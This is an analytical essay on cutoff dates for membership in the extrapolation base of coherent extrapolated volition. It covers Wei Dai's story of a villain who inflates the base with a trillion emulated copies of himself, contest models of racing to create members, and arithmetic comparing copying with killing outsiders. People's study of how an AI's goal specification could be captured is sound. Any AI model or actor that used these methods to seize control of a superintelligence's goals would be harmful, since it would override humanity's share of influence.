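# Cutoff dates for membership in an AI's extrapolation base

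## What an extrapolation base is and how it could be inflated

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should try to achieve. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act on the wishes they turned out to share. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI works out and combines. Members influence everything the AI goes on to do, so anyone able to create new members has a reason to do so. Creating beings to gain more influence through the base is called inflation. One defence is a cutoff date, under which a being counts only if it existed on a certain day.

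### The proposal of 2004

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Extrapolation means working out what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts, starting from what he wants and believes now.

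CEV applies the same step to all of humanity and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were closer to the kind of people they hope to be, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. The third condition deals with wishes that people would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth requires the AI to model people living and arguing together, because people change one another's minds. To do all this, the AI needs a model of each person's mind, which might be a complete readout of the brain or only an approximation.

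The "coherent" part means that the AI acts where billions of extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, but Yudkowsky intended the strength and clarity of their wishes to count too. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also thought blocking an action should take less agreement than bringing one about.

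Yudkowsky called the whole procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning the process the AI runs first. It is meant to find out what humanity wants to replace it with, which might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or an orderly shutdown. He chose this design because he expected the programmers to make mistakes, and a process that can rewrite itself gives humanity a way to correct them. While finishing the paper, he had second thoughts about his rules on agreement. He suggested that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely, since a process that always requires compromise would be very hard to improve.

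That makes the membership of the first round unusually important. Yudkowsky acknowledged a real possibility that a selfish majority would rewrite the process to exclude everyone else. He declined to have the programmers rule this out in advance, because he thought that by fixing the outcome they would themselves be taking over the world.

He also wanted to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. As a test, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side could usefully tell the other to follow its values, but each could advise the other to include everyone. He wrote that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

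Yudkowsky did not define "everyone" precisely. He wrote that the programmers should start from "humanity's billions as they exist today", and that the majority could then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round. Elsewhere he refers to the billions "now in existence", but he gives no date. Taken literally, "today" was a day in 2004, and by October 2026 a rule based on that date would exclude everyone under about 22. The more natural reading is the day on which the AI starts the extrapolation, called switch-on here, because Yudkowsky is describing what the programmers feed into the first round. A later article on the explanatory website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is closer to that reading. It refers to "currently existing humans" and proposes "the people who are still alive" as the extrapolation base, but it also gives no date.

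### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

Six years after the paper, a short story by the cryptographer and programmer Wei Dai showed what an open date might allow. *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) is set in 2045. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 3 June 2010.

In the story, a villain called Dr. Evil has lost the race to build the first machine intelligence to the Singularity Institute, the old name of Yudkowsky's organisation. The Institute's AI is in final testing, and CEV will start in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run an emulation of it, which is a working copy of a person's mind on a computer, but his emulations run far too slowly to help him catch up. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that emulations, being software, could be copied cheaply, and that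 the copies would then diverge from one another.

Then he sees that he doesn't need to catch up. CEV is supposed to give equal weight to every human being, and an uploaded human is surely human. He could upload himself and make a trillion copies, but he has storage for only a few hundred. Compression solves that, because a trillion identical files take up little more space than one. But the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so Dr. Evil gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, and the trillion just fits. Then he waits for the following week.

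If every member of the base has equal weight, and there are N other people and c copies, the other people's share of the base is N / (N + c). With ten billion other people and a trillion copies, it is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. With the six billion people in Yudkowsky's paper, it is about 0.6%.

| Copies made | Share left to ten billion other people |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50% |
| 90 billion | 10% |
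| 1 trillion | about 1% |

Dr. Evil could get much of what he wants with far fewer than a trillion copies. If a determined 10% can block what a lukewarm majority prefers, as in Yudkowsky's illustration, then about 1.1 billion copies would be enough to obstruct ten billion people. The copies would also agree with one another far more closely than any real group of that size. He never has to run them for long or all at once, so even a trillion copies would mainly require disk space.

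Readers of the story raised several objections in the comments. One was that the trillion copies would oppose each other, because each would want to be the one that rules the world. That objection works only if the villain cares which copy rules. If he wants the world arranged to his taste, or destroyed, the copies share a goal. Another commenter expected extrapolation to reform Dr. Evil, so that a better-informed version of him might even wish to undo the trick. That might happen, but it is a weak defence because it relies on every possible attacker being good underneath.

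A more serious objection is that CEV is not a headcount. On this view, the AI would study how humans reason about right and wrong and build on that, without consulting every individual mind, so a trillion extra minds of the same kind would change little. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own text, in which he wrote that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual and described the result as a "statistical aggregate of humankind". If 99% of the members were Dr. Evil, the aggregate would closely resemble him.

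Yudkowsky's paper describes a possible safeguard, the Last Judge, one trusted person who looks at the outcome before the AI acts and can only approve or stop it. A Last Judge might well stop Dr. Evil. But the archive would still be there on the next attempt, so the veto would replace the takeover with a stalemate unless somebody changed the membership rule.

Some commenters proposed changing how minds are weighted instead. If very similar minds shared a single vote, copies would be harmless, but identical twins and close-knit cultures might lose part of their say, while people with very unusual minds would gain influence. A commenter called Blueberry considered weighting by hours of distinct experience. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours (about 34 years) would count as one person, and a copy with one new hour would count as 1/300,000 of a person. A trillion copies would then weigh as much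 as 3.3 million people. Ten trillion would weigh as much as only 33 million, so they would not swamp humanity as Blueberry feared. However, anyone with fast computers could manufacture hours of experience as well as copies.

A cutoff date avoids these questions about how alike two minds are, but it needs a rule for copies. Each of Dr. Evil's trillion copies remembers his childhood and could claim to have existed, as Dr. Evil, on any day before the upload. For the date to exclude them, the rule must either treat a copy as coming into existence when someone makes it or give all copies of one person a single shared membership.

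### Three dates on one timeline

How a cutoff works in practice depends on where it falls relative to switch-on and to the announcement date, which is the day the public learns that a cutoff will apply. Suppose the announcement comes in 2030 and switch-on in 2045. A cutoff in 2025 would be retroactive, while one in 2040 would give people ten years' notice. If the cutoff were secret, the public would learn in 2030 that there was one, but not its date. The table shows who would be in the base in each case, assuming that members must also still be alive at switch-on.

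| | Past cutoff (2025) | Future cutoff (2040) | Secret cutoff (some day from 2025 to 2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult born in 2000 | In | In | In |
| Child born in 2028 | Out | In | Depends on the day |
| Child born in 2035 | Out | In | Depends on the day |
| Copy made in 2035 to gain weight | Out | In | Depends on the day |
| Copy made in the week before switch-on | Out | Out | Out, unless the day falls in that week |

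The past date excludes the child born in 2028, even though nobody could have had her in order to beat the cutoff, because nobody yet knew there would be one. She is 17 at switch-on, which makes her one of the later-born people, those alive at switch-on who were born after the cutoff. The future date includes her, but it also includes every copy that somebody thought to make by 2040. Any date treats a child born in 2035 and a copy made in 2035 alike, because it ignores why each of them exists.

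The announcement-timing problem is that a cutoff announced in advance invites a race to create members before it, while one that has already passed leaves out people born since. Moving the date earlier or later reduces one problem but worsens the other. With no cutoff, switch-on becomes the deadline, as in Wei Dai's story, where a week's notice gives Dr. Evil enough time to create members. Keeping the date secret is meant to prevent the race, but it would still exclude some people born later. Another option is to treat the first list of members as provisional and let those members vote others in.

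CEV is particularly exposed to the problem because its supporters want to announce it early. According to Arbital, one of its main purposes is to give people something they can agree on now, so that they can make commitments binding whoever builds the AI later. Arbital also describes CEV as unsuitable for a project's first advanced AI, which should do a more limited job, and suggests it as a goal for the second. Announcing CEV early and leaving it for a second AI both allow more time to create members before the AI is switched on.

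People can already inflate the base without emulations by having more children, though this is slower. The base can also grow unintentionally. One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches to test trillions of hypotheses, planning to merge them when he has the answer. If the AI were switched on before he merged them, he would hold nearly all the weight in the base.

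Little has been written directly about cutoff dates, and most of it is in forum threads and comments. Wei Dai's story drew about two hundred comments, but only a few discuss dates. Blueberry suggested admitting, in the first round, only people born before a certain time, "say 2005". Another commenter proposed using the moment the idea of CEV first appeared. A third raised the year 2000 and immediately asked why 1900 would not be fairer, since some groups had grown faster than others in between. Someone else suggested running CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards, then admitted that he would distrust any organisation that did so. The commenters wrote a few sentences each, and none estimated how many people would try to beat a cutoff date or how those left out would respond.

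Much of the evidence on both points therefore comes from law and economics. Governments have had to set cutoff dates for citizenship, land reform and resettlement schemes, and people have had strong reasons to qualify before those dates. But no government has yet had to deal with an applicant that could multiply into a trillion within a week.

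## The case for counting everyone alive at switch-on

The simplest rule makes a member of everyone alive when the AI is switched on. The fullest defence of this rule is in the Arbital article, which dates from 2016 according to the forum post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Most of the defence concerns how people who don't trust one another could agree on any rule.

### A line that strangers could agree on

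Suppose Alice asks the public to support an AI that extrapolates her wishes and ignores Bob's. Nobody has seen the results yet, so she can't show people that her extrapolated wishes would be closer to theirs than Bob's would, and they have no reason to prefer her. The obvious alternative is to extrapolate everybody. Arbital calls this a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, meaning an option that people can settle on without bargaining because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

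The rule of counting everyone alive at switch-on can be stated in one line, and it covers everyone who could help the project, obstruct it or complain about being excluded. It also leaves room for correction, since the members could still give others a say.

The article first tests the rule on mammals. Programmers who included mammals in the base could not easily undo it if it proved a mistake, and extrapolated animals might want appalling things, such as ruling over other suffering animals. Both points are reasonable, but they would equally justify a team in extrapolating only itself. That team could say that including strangers might be a mistake, that its own extrapolated wishes would correct the omission if necessary, and that strangers might want something horrible.

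The article instead argues that a person who wants animals protected should use some of her own influence to protect them, because the programmers have no grounds for favouring her over a neighbour who doesn't care. She doesn't need to be in the majority, because strong wishes count for more and few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet human needs. Mammals neither fund the project nor get angry about being excluded.

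The dead are a harder case, because some of them did contribute. The article mentions the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on machines more intelligent than people, and the physicist Leo Szilard. Their wishes are also likely to be closer to ours than those of any animal. The argument for leaving them out rests on keeping the boundary simple, not on what the dead deserve. The living can vote to include Szilard if they would think it fair, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". There is also a practical reason to leave him out, since the AI would have to model his mind and nobody can now examine his brain.

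Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't rebuke anyone either, at least for now. The article includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, because their relatives might take offence, and because exceptions would complicate the boundary. (Whether the same reasons protect people born after a cutoff is a question for later.)

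The article also includes "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)", meaning people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them. This complicates the cutoff, because the law counts these people as dead, so "alive" must here mean something like "recoverable". But Dr. Evil's archive of compressed copies is recoverable too, so anyone who includes a frozen brain that isn't thinking needs a further reason to exclude a stored emulation that isn't running.

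### Membership as the price of cooperation

Some supporters argue that the builders offer places in the base to people whose cooperation they need, not as a reward for moral worth. On this view, each person would prefer that the AI follow her own values, but accepts an equal share because the others could stop her from taking more. They add that animals can be left out of the base and still be considered, because some people in it care about them.

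For example, someone may think that spiders matter and still not want them to hold half the influence over the future, because spiders like to trap and eat other animals.

Critics find this unjust when the outsiders are more like us. If only a quarter of a society's thinking beings were human, the other three quarters would depend on human goodwill. One critic compared it to including only Americans and hoping they would look after foreigners. Supporters answer that a wiser humanity could settle such questions later. But a humanity that didn't care enough on reflection would never extend membership, so this answer depends on who is in the first base.

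The cooperation argument also doesn't prove that shares should be equal. In an early version, a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* argued that people have reason to share control only under pressure, and that only those who are present, and presumably know about the project, can exert pressure, so there was no need to include the dead or people not yet born. Wei Dai replied that this didn't explain why Yudkowsky opposed all unequal weights, including weights based on geopolitical power, which another commenter, Roko, thought might be necessary if major governments became involved. Dai thought Yudkowsky was actually motivated by fairness for its own sake and a belief that humanity's volition was more likely to turn out well than his own.

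Dai's reply is strong. Someone who wanted only cooperation would offer a head of state more than a shepherd, and would offer an uncontacted tribe nothing. To get from cooperation to counting everyone alive equally, supporters need either the moral reasons Arbital gives for including the powerless or an argument that no other deal would hold.

They do have an argument of the second kind. Outsiders will want to check what goal the developers have given the AI, and a short rule is easier to check. Allowing one exception also invites others. If vegans refuse to join unless animals are counted, and others refuse unless their ancestors or descendants are, no agreement survives. People without power gain most from a rule simple enough for them all to rally around. This seems right for a public campaign, but it is less convincing for a closed meeting of a few governments and companies, which can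 negotiate a complicated division in private and may never need strangers to guess what it is.

Arbital itself makes one concession to the people doing the building. It imagines that 90% of humanity turn out to be "selfish bastards", who even after extrapolation would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The proposed remedy has several steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and lets them accept or reject the result without editing it.
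3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from all existing humans, but discards those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

This check would catch Dr. Evil without a cutoff date, because the third step discards his copies. It would not catch a copier who sincerely cared about other people's wishes, however many copies he made. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which weakens the claim that the rule favours no one.

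### Rival weightings

A commenter on the Arbital article (unnamed in the archived copy) denied that the living are an obvious group for people to agree on. One person might want equal weight for every creature that the AI could plausibly extrapolate, while a rich person might want weight to follow current influence. A traditionalist might want to count all humans who have ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought that none of these rules, nor equal weight for the living, was so compelling that people couldn't argue for another.

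People alive at switch-on stand out from most of the other candidates. Nobody can name the people who would have existed, and the brains of nearly everyone who has died are gone. The serious competitor is weighting people by their current influence, because that is roughly what they get if they can't reach an agreement.

The commenter argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have nothing to gain by breaking away. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose defection could do the most damage. The comment compares the problem to one facing a dictator who takes over the world tomorrow and wants to behave decently. People would justifiably object whether he redistributed everything equally or left everything as it is.

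Many people care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and their wishes compete for resources however large the total. Shares would therefore matter to them even if a superintelligence created enormous wealth. The commenter accepted that, with so much wealth, shares would hardly matter to people who just want happy, normal lives.

The reply to this comment pointed to two new sections of the article, on selfish majorities and on why to include everyone, and predicted that they wouldn't satisfy the commenter. The sections explain why a team that already holds the power should share it, but they don't show that a rich investor would do better by accepting an equal share than by holding out for more.

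### Killing and prolonging life

Some critics share Yudkowsky's aim of giving nobody a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions, but think counting everyone alive fails to achieve it, because people can change who is alive. Besides making copies, people could prolong the lives of those whose values they like and let the others die. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested an "easier way" for Dr. Evil, which was to kill everyone else, or everyone who disagreed with him.

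Creating supporters takes fewer people than killing outsiders if a group wants less than half of the base, and more if it wants over half. Suppose the group has b members in a population of N and wants a share s. If it creates c new members who share its views, it needs (b + c) / (N + c) = s, so c = (sN − b) / (1 − s). If it instead kills d outsiders, it needs b / (N − d) = s, so d = (sN − b) / s. The ratio c / d is therefore s / (1 − s), which is below 1 when s is below one half. The table applies this to a group of one billion in a world of ten billion.

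| Share wanted | Members to create | Outsiders to kill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 billion | 5 billion |
| 50% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 90% | 80 billion | about 8.9 billion |

A group able to kill five billion people might not need CEV to get its way, but under some bargaining rules a much smaller share of members could get its way. Arbital suggests settling disagreements through Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views negotiate. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one version, in which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of members genuinely want everyone else in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would concede almost anything to the 1%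 to avoid that outcome. In a world of ten billion people, about 100 million copies would make up that 1%. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person meaningful influence over the adoption of preferences that refer to her. Yudkowsky's note instead rejects the random dictator as a starting point.

Prolonging life works more slowly. If 1% of a group would die each year, and the group prevents all of those deaths for ten years, it ends up about a tenth larger than it would have been. A group that would have made up 10% of the base would instead make up about 10.9%. Better life-extension technology could raise that figure, as could cryonics if frozen patients count. A rule to undo this effect would be hard to write, because the extra members are ordinary people who were already entitled to a place.

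The main answer to the critics is that people can already gain from war and murder, which gives evil people a motive for both. Police, armies and the threat of retaliation hold them back. If those defences fail before switch-on, humanity is probably finished whatever the membership rule is. On this view, CEV adds little to a danger we have to manage anyway.

That covers much ordinary violence, particularly where the killers want land or power for its own sake. It covers less of the violence that the rule itself would encourage, because a larger share of the base could shape the future permanently, whereas others may later take back what a war wins today. Deterrence also depends on somebody being able to punish the killers afterwards, and killers who struck just before switch-on might expect the AI to protect them. Keeping one's friends alive with better medicine is not a crime, so nothing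 deters it.

A deeper difficulty is that every population already reflects past killing. The commenter Jiro pointed out that no one proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the base to make up for those Rome wiped out. If a population reduced by mass murder is acceptable, Jiro asked, why isn't one enlarged by mass uploading? Gunnar Zarncke answered that intentions matter. Rome wasn't trying to influence CEV, and societies stop holding ancient crimes against the descendants of those who committed them. He would ignore only changes made on purpose to gain influence over CEV. The distinction is sensible, but an AI could apply it to killings only by estimating what the victims would have wanted, which brings back the problem of extrapolating the dead.

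A cutoff date doesn't remove the motive to kill if members must still be alive at switch-on. It stops new people from counting, but someone could still reduce the opposition by killing members after the date. To remove that motive, the rule would have to count everyone alive on the date, even those who died before switch-on, and the AI would need enough information about each of them to work out their wishes.

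### A population that keeps changing

One person who defended counting the living worried that a calculation that kept updating its list of members might never settle on an answer, because people are continually born, grow up and die. The suggested remedy was to count only the people alive at an exact timestamp.

The doubt applies only if the AI keeps revising the list. If it fixes the list at switch-on, the calculation has a definite set of people, and babies born an hour later can affect the result only if members care about them. Fixing the list also prevents the AI from affecting its own instructions by influencing who is born or who dies while it works. But it makes switch-on a cutoff date, and people could race to change the membership before then, as with any other date announced in advance.

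## Why an announced future date sets off a race

A cutoff date years ahead includes everyone alive at the announcement, but it also gives anyone who wants extra weight a deadline for creating new members. Whether people create them depends on how much influence each new member brings and how much money and effort it takes to create one.

### What an extra member is worth

Suppose a group of people want the same things from the AI. The group has n members in a base of N, and it creates m more who share its wishes. Its share rises from n/N to (n + m)/(N + m). Subtracting the first fraction from the second gives [N(n + m) − n(N + m)] / [N(N + m)]. The two Nn terms cancel, which leaves:

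gain in share = m(N − n) / (N(N + m))

If a group of one billion in a base of ten billion adds a billion members, its share rises from 10% to about 18.2%, a gain of 8.2 percentage points. The next billion raises it to 25%, a gain of 6.8 points. A group that already has nine of the ten billion gains only 0.9 points from an extra billion, because few outsiders are left to dilute. Small groups therefore have the most to gain. A person who copies herself once almost exactly doubles her share, and each further copy adds nearly as much until the copies are a sizeable part of the base.

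### A contest between equal groups

The formula describes one group growing while the others stay the same size. If the others respond, they are all in what economists call a contest, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and nobody gets the money back. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón traces the study of contests to work by Gordon Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger in 1974 on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture wealth instead of creating it. In Corchón's first example, two political parties buy advertising, and each party's chance of winning office is its own spending divided by the two parties' total.

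Membership works the same way if the AI counts each member equally, except that a group wins a share of the influence instead of a chance at all of it. The mathematics does not change, because success in these models can mean either the probability of victory or the proportion of the prize won, as Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

Suppose there are k equal groups of n members each. The prize is worth V in total, the AI divides it by headcount, and each new member costs c. If a group ends up with g members in a base of T, one more member raises its share by about (T − g)/T². The group goes on adding members as long as V(T − g)/T² is more than c. Since the groups are alike, they all stop at the same size, so T = kg. Setting V(k − 1)/(k²g) equal to c gives that size:

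g = (k − 1)V / (k²c)

A group adds members only if this is larger than the n it started with, which requires:

c < (k − 1)V / (k²n)

The right-hand side is the average value of a place in the base, V/(kn), multiplied by (k − 1)/k because a new member dilutes the shares of the group's own people as well as those of its rivals. With two groups, half of the newcomer's share comes from the group's own side, so a new member is worth half the value of an average place to the group.

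In an invented example, two groups of 4 billion compete for a prize of $1.6 quadrillion, or $200,000 for each person alive. At first, a group gains by adding a member if doing so costs less than $100,000. If each new member costs $10,000, each group adds 36 billion members and grows to 40 billion. Together they spend $720 trillion, and each still has half the base. The table shows why neither stops, by comparing the value of each group's share after subtracting its spending.

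| | Group A is left with | Group B is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither grows | $800 trillion | $800 trillion |
| Only A grows to 40 billion | $1,095 trillion | $145 trillion |
| Both grow to 40 billion | $440 trillion | $440 trillion |

Group A does better by growing whether or not B grows, and the same is true of B. Both would prefer the first row, but each has a reason to leave it.

Cheaper members do not make the race cheaper. As the price falls, the groups buy so many more that total spending rises.

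| Cost of a new member | Members the two groups add | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | None | None |
| $50,000 | 8 billion | $400 trillion |
| $10,000 | 72 billion | $720 trillion |
| $1,000 | 792 billion | $792 trillion |
| $1 | About 800 trillion | About $800 trillion |

Total spending is (k − 1)V/k − ckn, so when ckn is small relative to the prize V, it is close to half the prize with two groups and 90% of it with ten. It never exceeds the prize, although economists have studied contests in which spending does.

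The spending is pure waste only if nobody values the new members for their own sake. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better might welcome 72 billion extra people. But an equal division of the prize would then give each of the original members $20,000 instead of $200,000.

### Who would actually race

*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* states that Tullock's game usually assumes players who know everything relevant, are indifferent to risk and move at the same time. The membership version also assumes that a group of billions acts as a single decision-maker and that every group has the same costs.

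The first of these makes a baby race look more likely than it is. In the example, a new member is at first worth $100,000 to a group of 4 billion, or about a four-hundredth of a cent to each existing member. No couple would have a child for that, so the race would need a government or a religious movement that could pay or pressure parents. A lone person who copies himself doesn't have to persuade anyone. He bears the cost and gets the whole benefit, and because he has no group to dilute, his break-even price is close to the full $200,000.

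The assumption that both groups have equal costs matters even more. Suppose that group A can make a member for $100 and group B still has to pay $10,000. If B stays at 4 billion members, A's best choice is to add about 245 billion for $24.5 trillion, which gives it about 98% of the base. An extra member would then be worth only about $6,200 to B, less than it costs, so B adds none. This race wastes far less money than the one with equal costs, but the group with the cheaper method ends up with almost the whole base.

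The two groups could agree not to race, since both would gain from keeping the agreement, but they would need some way to check on each other. Copies would be harder to detect than pregnancies, because Dr. Evil could store his trillion copies in one compressed archive, while a government can hardly hide a few billion pregnancies.

### Children and copies

Pregnancy takes about nine months, and the number of births depends on the number of women able to have children. If a group of 4 billion normally has 65 million births a year and doubles that for ten years, it gains 650 million extra members. If another group of 4 billion does nothing unusual, the first group's share of the combined population rises from 50% to about 54%.

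The figure to compare with the break-even price is the cost of having a baby by the cutoff, not the full cost of raising a child. Arbital would include very young children, so a baby born the day before the cutoff would count as much as an adult, and its parents would pay most of the cost of raising it after that date. If the baby must still be alive at switch-on, the cost of looking after it until then counts too, and that might take months or decades.

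A group also can't count on its children to share its wishes. If only a fraction q of the new members do, the group's gain becomes m(qN − n) / (N(N + m)), which is positive only when q is larger than n/N, the group's original share. A group with half the base gains nothing if half its children share its wishes, and if three quarters do, it gets half the gain it would have had if they all did. It's hard to guess what q would be for babies. Yudkowsky pointed out that the idea of an infant growing into an adult human comes from its genes and its parents, and isn't in its mind at six months. If the AI has to supply most of what turns an infant into someone with opinions, the parents' opinions may have little to do with the result.

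An emulation has none of these drawbacks. The first one requires scanning a brain, which nobody can do yet and which could be very expensive. After that, the only costs are copying and storage. If every emulation can be copied once an hour, one becomes about 1.1 trillion (2^40) in forty hours. Each copy starts with its maker's memories and aims, so q is close to 1 unless the copies run long enough to change their minds. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the announced date is only a week away, which is enough time because Dr. Evil has already developed the scanner.

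A distant date is therefore dangerous partly because it gives people time to develop the technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an emulation costs $1 million to make in 2030 and that the price halves every two years. With a cutoff in 2035, the price at the deadline would be about $177,000, and neither group in the example would add members. With a cutoff in 2040, it would be about $31,000. Each group would wait for the price to fall and then add 8.8 billion members just before the date, at a combined cost of $550 trillion. Setting the cutoff five years earlier would prevent this race. But once copying is cheap, any notice long enough to be useful would also be long enough for a race.

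### How rumours act as an announcement

People would usually learn of a cutoff in stages. They might hear that a committee was considering one, then that it preferred a future date, and then that it had chosen the date. Any of these stages can start the race. In Wei Dai's story, Dr. Evil learns that CEV is due to start, though no one officially warns him.

The model can include this by letting p be the chance that a member counts if created today but not if created later. The expected prize then falls from V to pV, so adding members now is worthwhile when c is less than p times the old threshold, which was $100,000 in the two-group example. If each member costs $10,000, a group should start as soon as it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a cutoff that would reward it. At 20%, its best size is already 8 billion, twice its starting size. If copies cost $100 each, any chance above one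 in a thousand is enough.

People who expect others to race have a further reason to start early. If the authorities notice a surge in new members, they may bring the date forward to exclude the new members. Anyone who foresees this will create members before the surge, and anyone who foresees that will start earlier still. A two-year public consultation on whether to have a cutoff would therefore give people two more years to create members.

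Early public support for CEV also strengthens the incentive to race, because every government or company that signs up makes it likelier that membership will be worth something, which raises p. The race could in principle begin with the first published suggestion, but p is tiny today and nobody can make an emulation, so there is no reason to expect anyone to be racing yet.

The authorities can lower p by committing never to choose a future date, since a member created today would then be too late. Keeping the date secret also lowers p, because people can't be sure they are in time. Either approach works only if people believe the authorities. Past citizenship and birth-date cutoffs are a better test of how people react than any formula.

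### Does headcount matter?

All of this assumes that the AI gives more weight to larger groups. Mitchell Porter objected in the comments on the story that CEV is not a headcount. "The C in CEV stands for Coherent, not Collective," he wrote. On his account, the AI would first find the right concepts to describe human decision-making, such as a person's ultimate values. It would then work out an improved version of that process by standards already implicit in it, and only then apply the result to the people actually living.

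Another commenter asked whether the procedure relied on everyone's preferences. Porter replied that deciding on principles was like working out an ethical theory and would not require looking into every mind "or even very many of them". For example, although human beings love food, sex and travel, none of these could be a basic value for the AI, because people can also form ideas about how to treat a creature that cares for none of them. The AI would look for whatever lets people form such ideas. He added that the method of combining people's wishes should come out of this study rather than be chosen by the programmers.

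If Porter is right, a few thousand varied people would be enough for the base, and nobody would have much reason to care whether it included those born after 2030. The race would disappear, and so would most of the dispute over the base.

Yudkowsky's paper offers him some support. It allows that most of the fine detail about individuals might prove too inconsistent to affect the outcome. It also suggests that approximate knowledge of the whole population might be enough if the AI can't model people precisely without creating new conscious beings. But its example of such knowledge is a headcount, a forecast with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. The paper also discusses 80% of humanity, in one coherent unit, voting to disenfranchise the other 20%, which makes sense only if the number of people on each side matters.

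Wei Dai accepted that CEV was not identical to preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. But he thought both gave each person equal weight when people want different things, a principle his story relies on. A commenter objected that a supervillain's values would not cohere with those of the many humans who didn't share them. Elithrion replied that the 99% who were Dr. Evil would cohere with one another more than the 1% who weren't.

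Dai also explained why looking for what is typically human would not necessarily stop the copies from influencing the result. He was responding to a proposal to extrapolate every possible human mind instead of the existing ones, which would require the AI to have a definition of "human", perhaps a prototype mind and a maximum distance from it. If the designers pick the prototype, they can get whatever result they like. If they use the average of all existing humans, Dr. Evil's copies become the average. Porter's approach is less exposed to this problem because the AI would look for a shared structure, not an average. But it would still have to distinguish traits of that structure from one person's peculiarities, and if it did so by how common each trait was, the copies would distort the answer.

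The opening comment under the story argued that if CEV is a sort of idealised democratic deliberation, emulations with "systematically unrepresentative values" could quickly become the majority once the hardware is cheap. A company might copy its most diligent employees a billion times simply because they are useful. Carl Shulman, who wrote the paper on emulations and superorganisms, noted in the same thread that any decision method that requires "counting people" has a similar problem. Under a future cutoff, all the working copies made before the date would be members, though nobody had made them to gain weight in the extrapolation.

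The evidence suggests that the number of people who hold a view matters. Porter describes a possible and perhaps better design, but Yudkowsky repeatedly measures agreement by proportions of humanity, and Arbital gives every person equal weight. Anyone relying on Porter's version would have to build it deliberately and convince potential racers that it was in use.

### If weight is not proportional to numbers

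Arbital does say that CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", and there are several ways for weight to depart from a simple count.

One remedy is to make a group's weight rise more slowly than its size. Suppose weight is size raised to a power r, so that with r = ½ a group four times as large has only twice the weight. The price per member below which adding members pays and the groups' final size are then both multiplied by r. In the two-group example with r = ½, that price falls from $100,000 to $50,000, and at $10,000 a member the groups spend $320 trillion instead of $720 trillion. Setting r at one tenth would stop the race at $10,000 a member, but not at any lower price. The rule also requires the AI to sort people into groups, and a group could gain weight by posing as several smaller ones.

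Counting strength of feeling makes things worse. If a determined 10% can offset a lukewarm 60%, as Yudkowsky suggested, one firm believer carries as much weight as six lukewarm people. An inflator would then gain six times as much weight by copying a fanatic as by copying a lukewarm person. He also has another advantage over parents, because he can choose a mind whose opinions he already knows.

Under other rules, influence depends on reaching a particular level of support. Hirshleifer describes contests in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than the ratio, which produces an S-shaped curve where a small lead can matter a great deal. CEV might behave like this if a large enough majority, say 80%, could rewrite the whole process. If there were two groups of 4 billion, one of them would need 12 billion new members to reach 80%. At $10,000 each, control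 of everything would cost $120 trillion. Extra members might be worth little below 80% and would be worth nothing above it.

Vetoes create a similar but lower target. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about, so a minority could stop growing once it was large enough to block. More groups could reach that size, and if enough of them did, the AI might be allowed to do almost nothing. Yudkowsky's instructions for a young AI in that position are to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely. A race for vetoes could therefore prevent CEV from being carried out, leaving no group with what it wanted.

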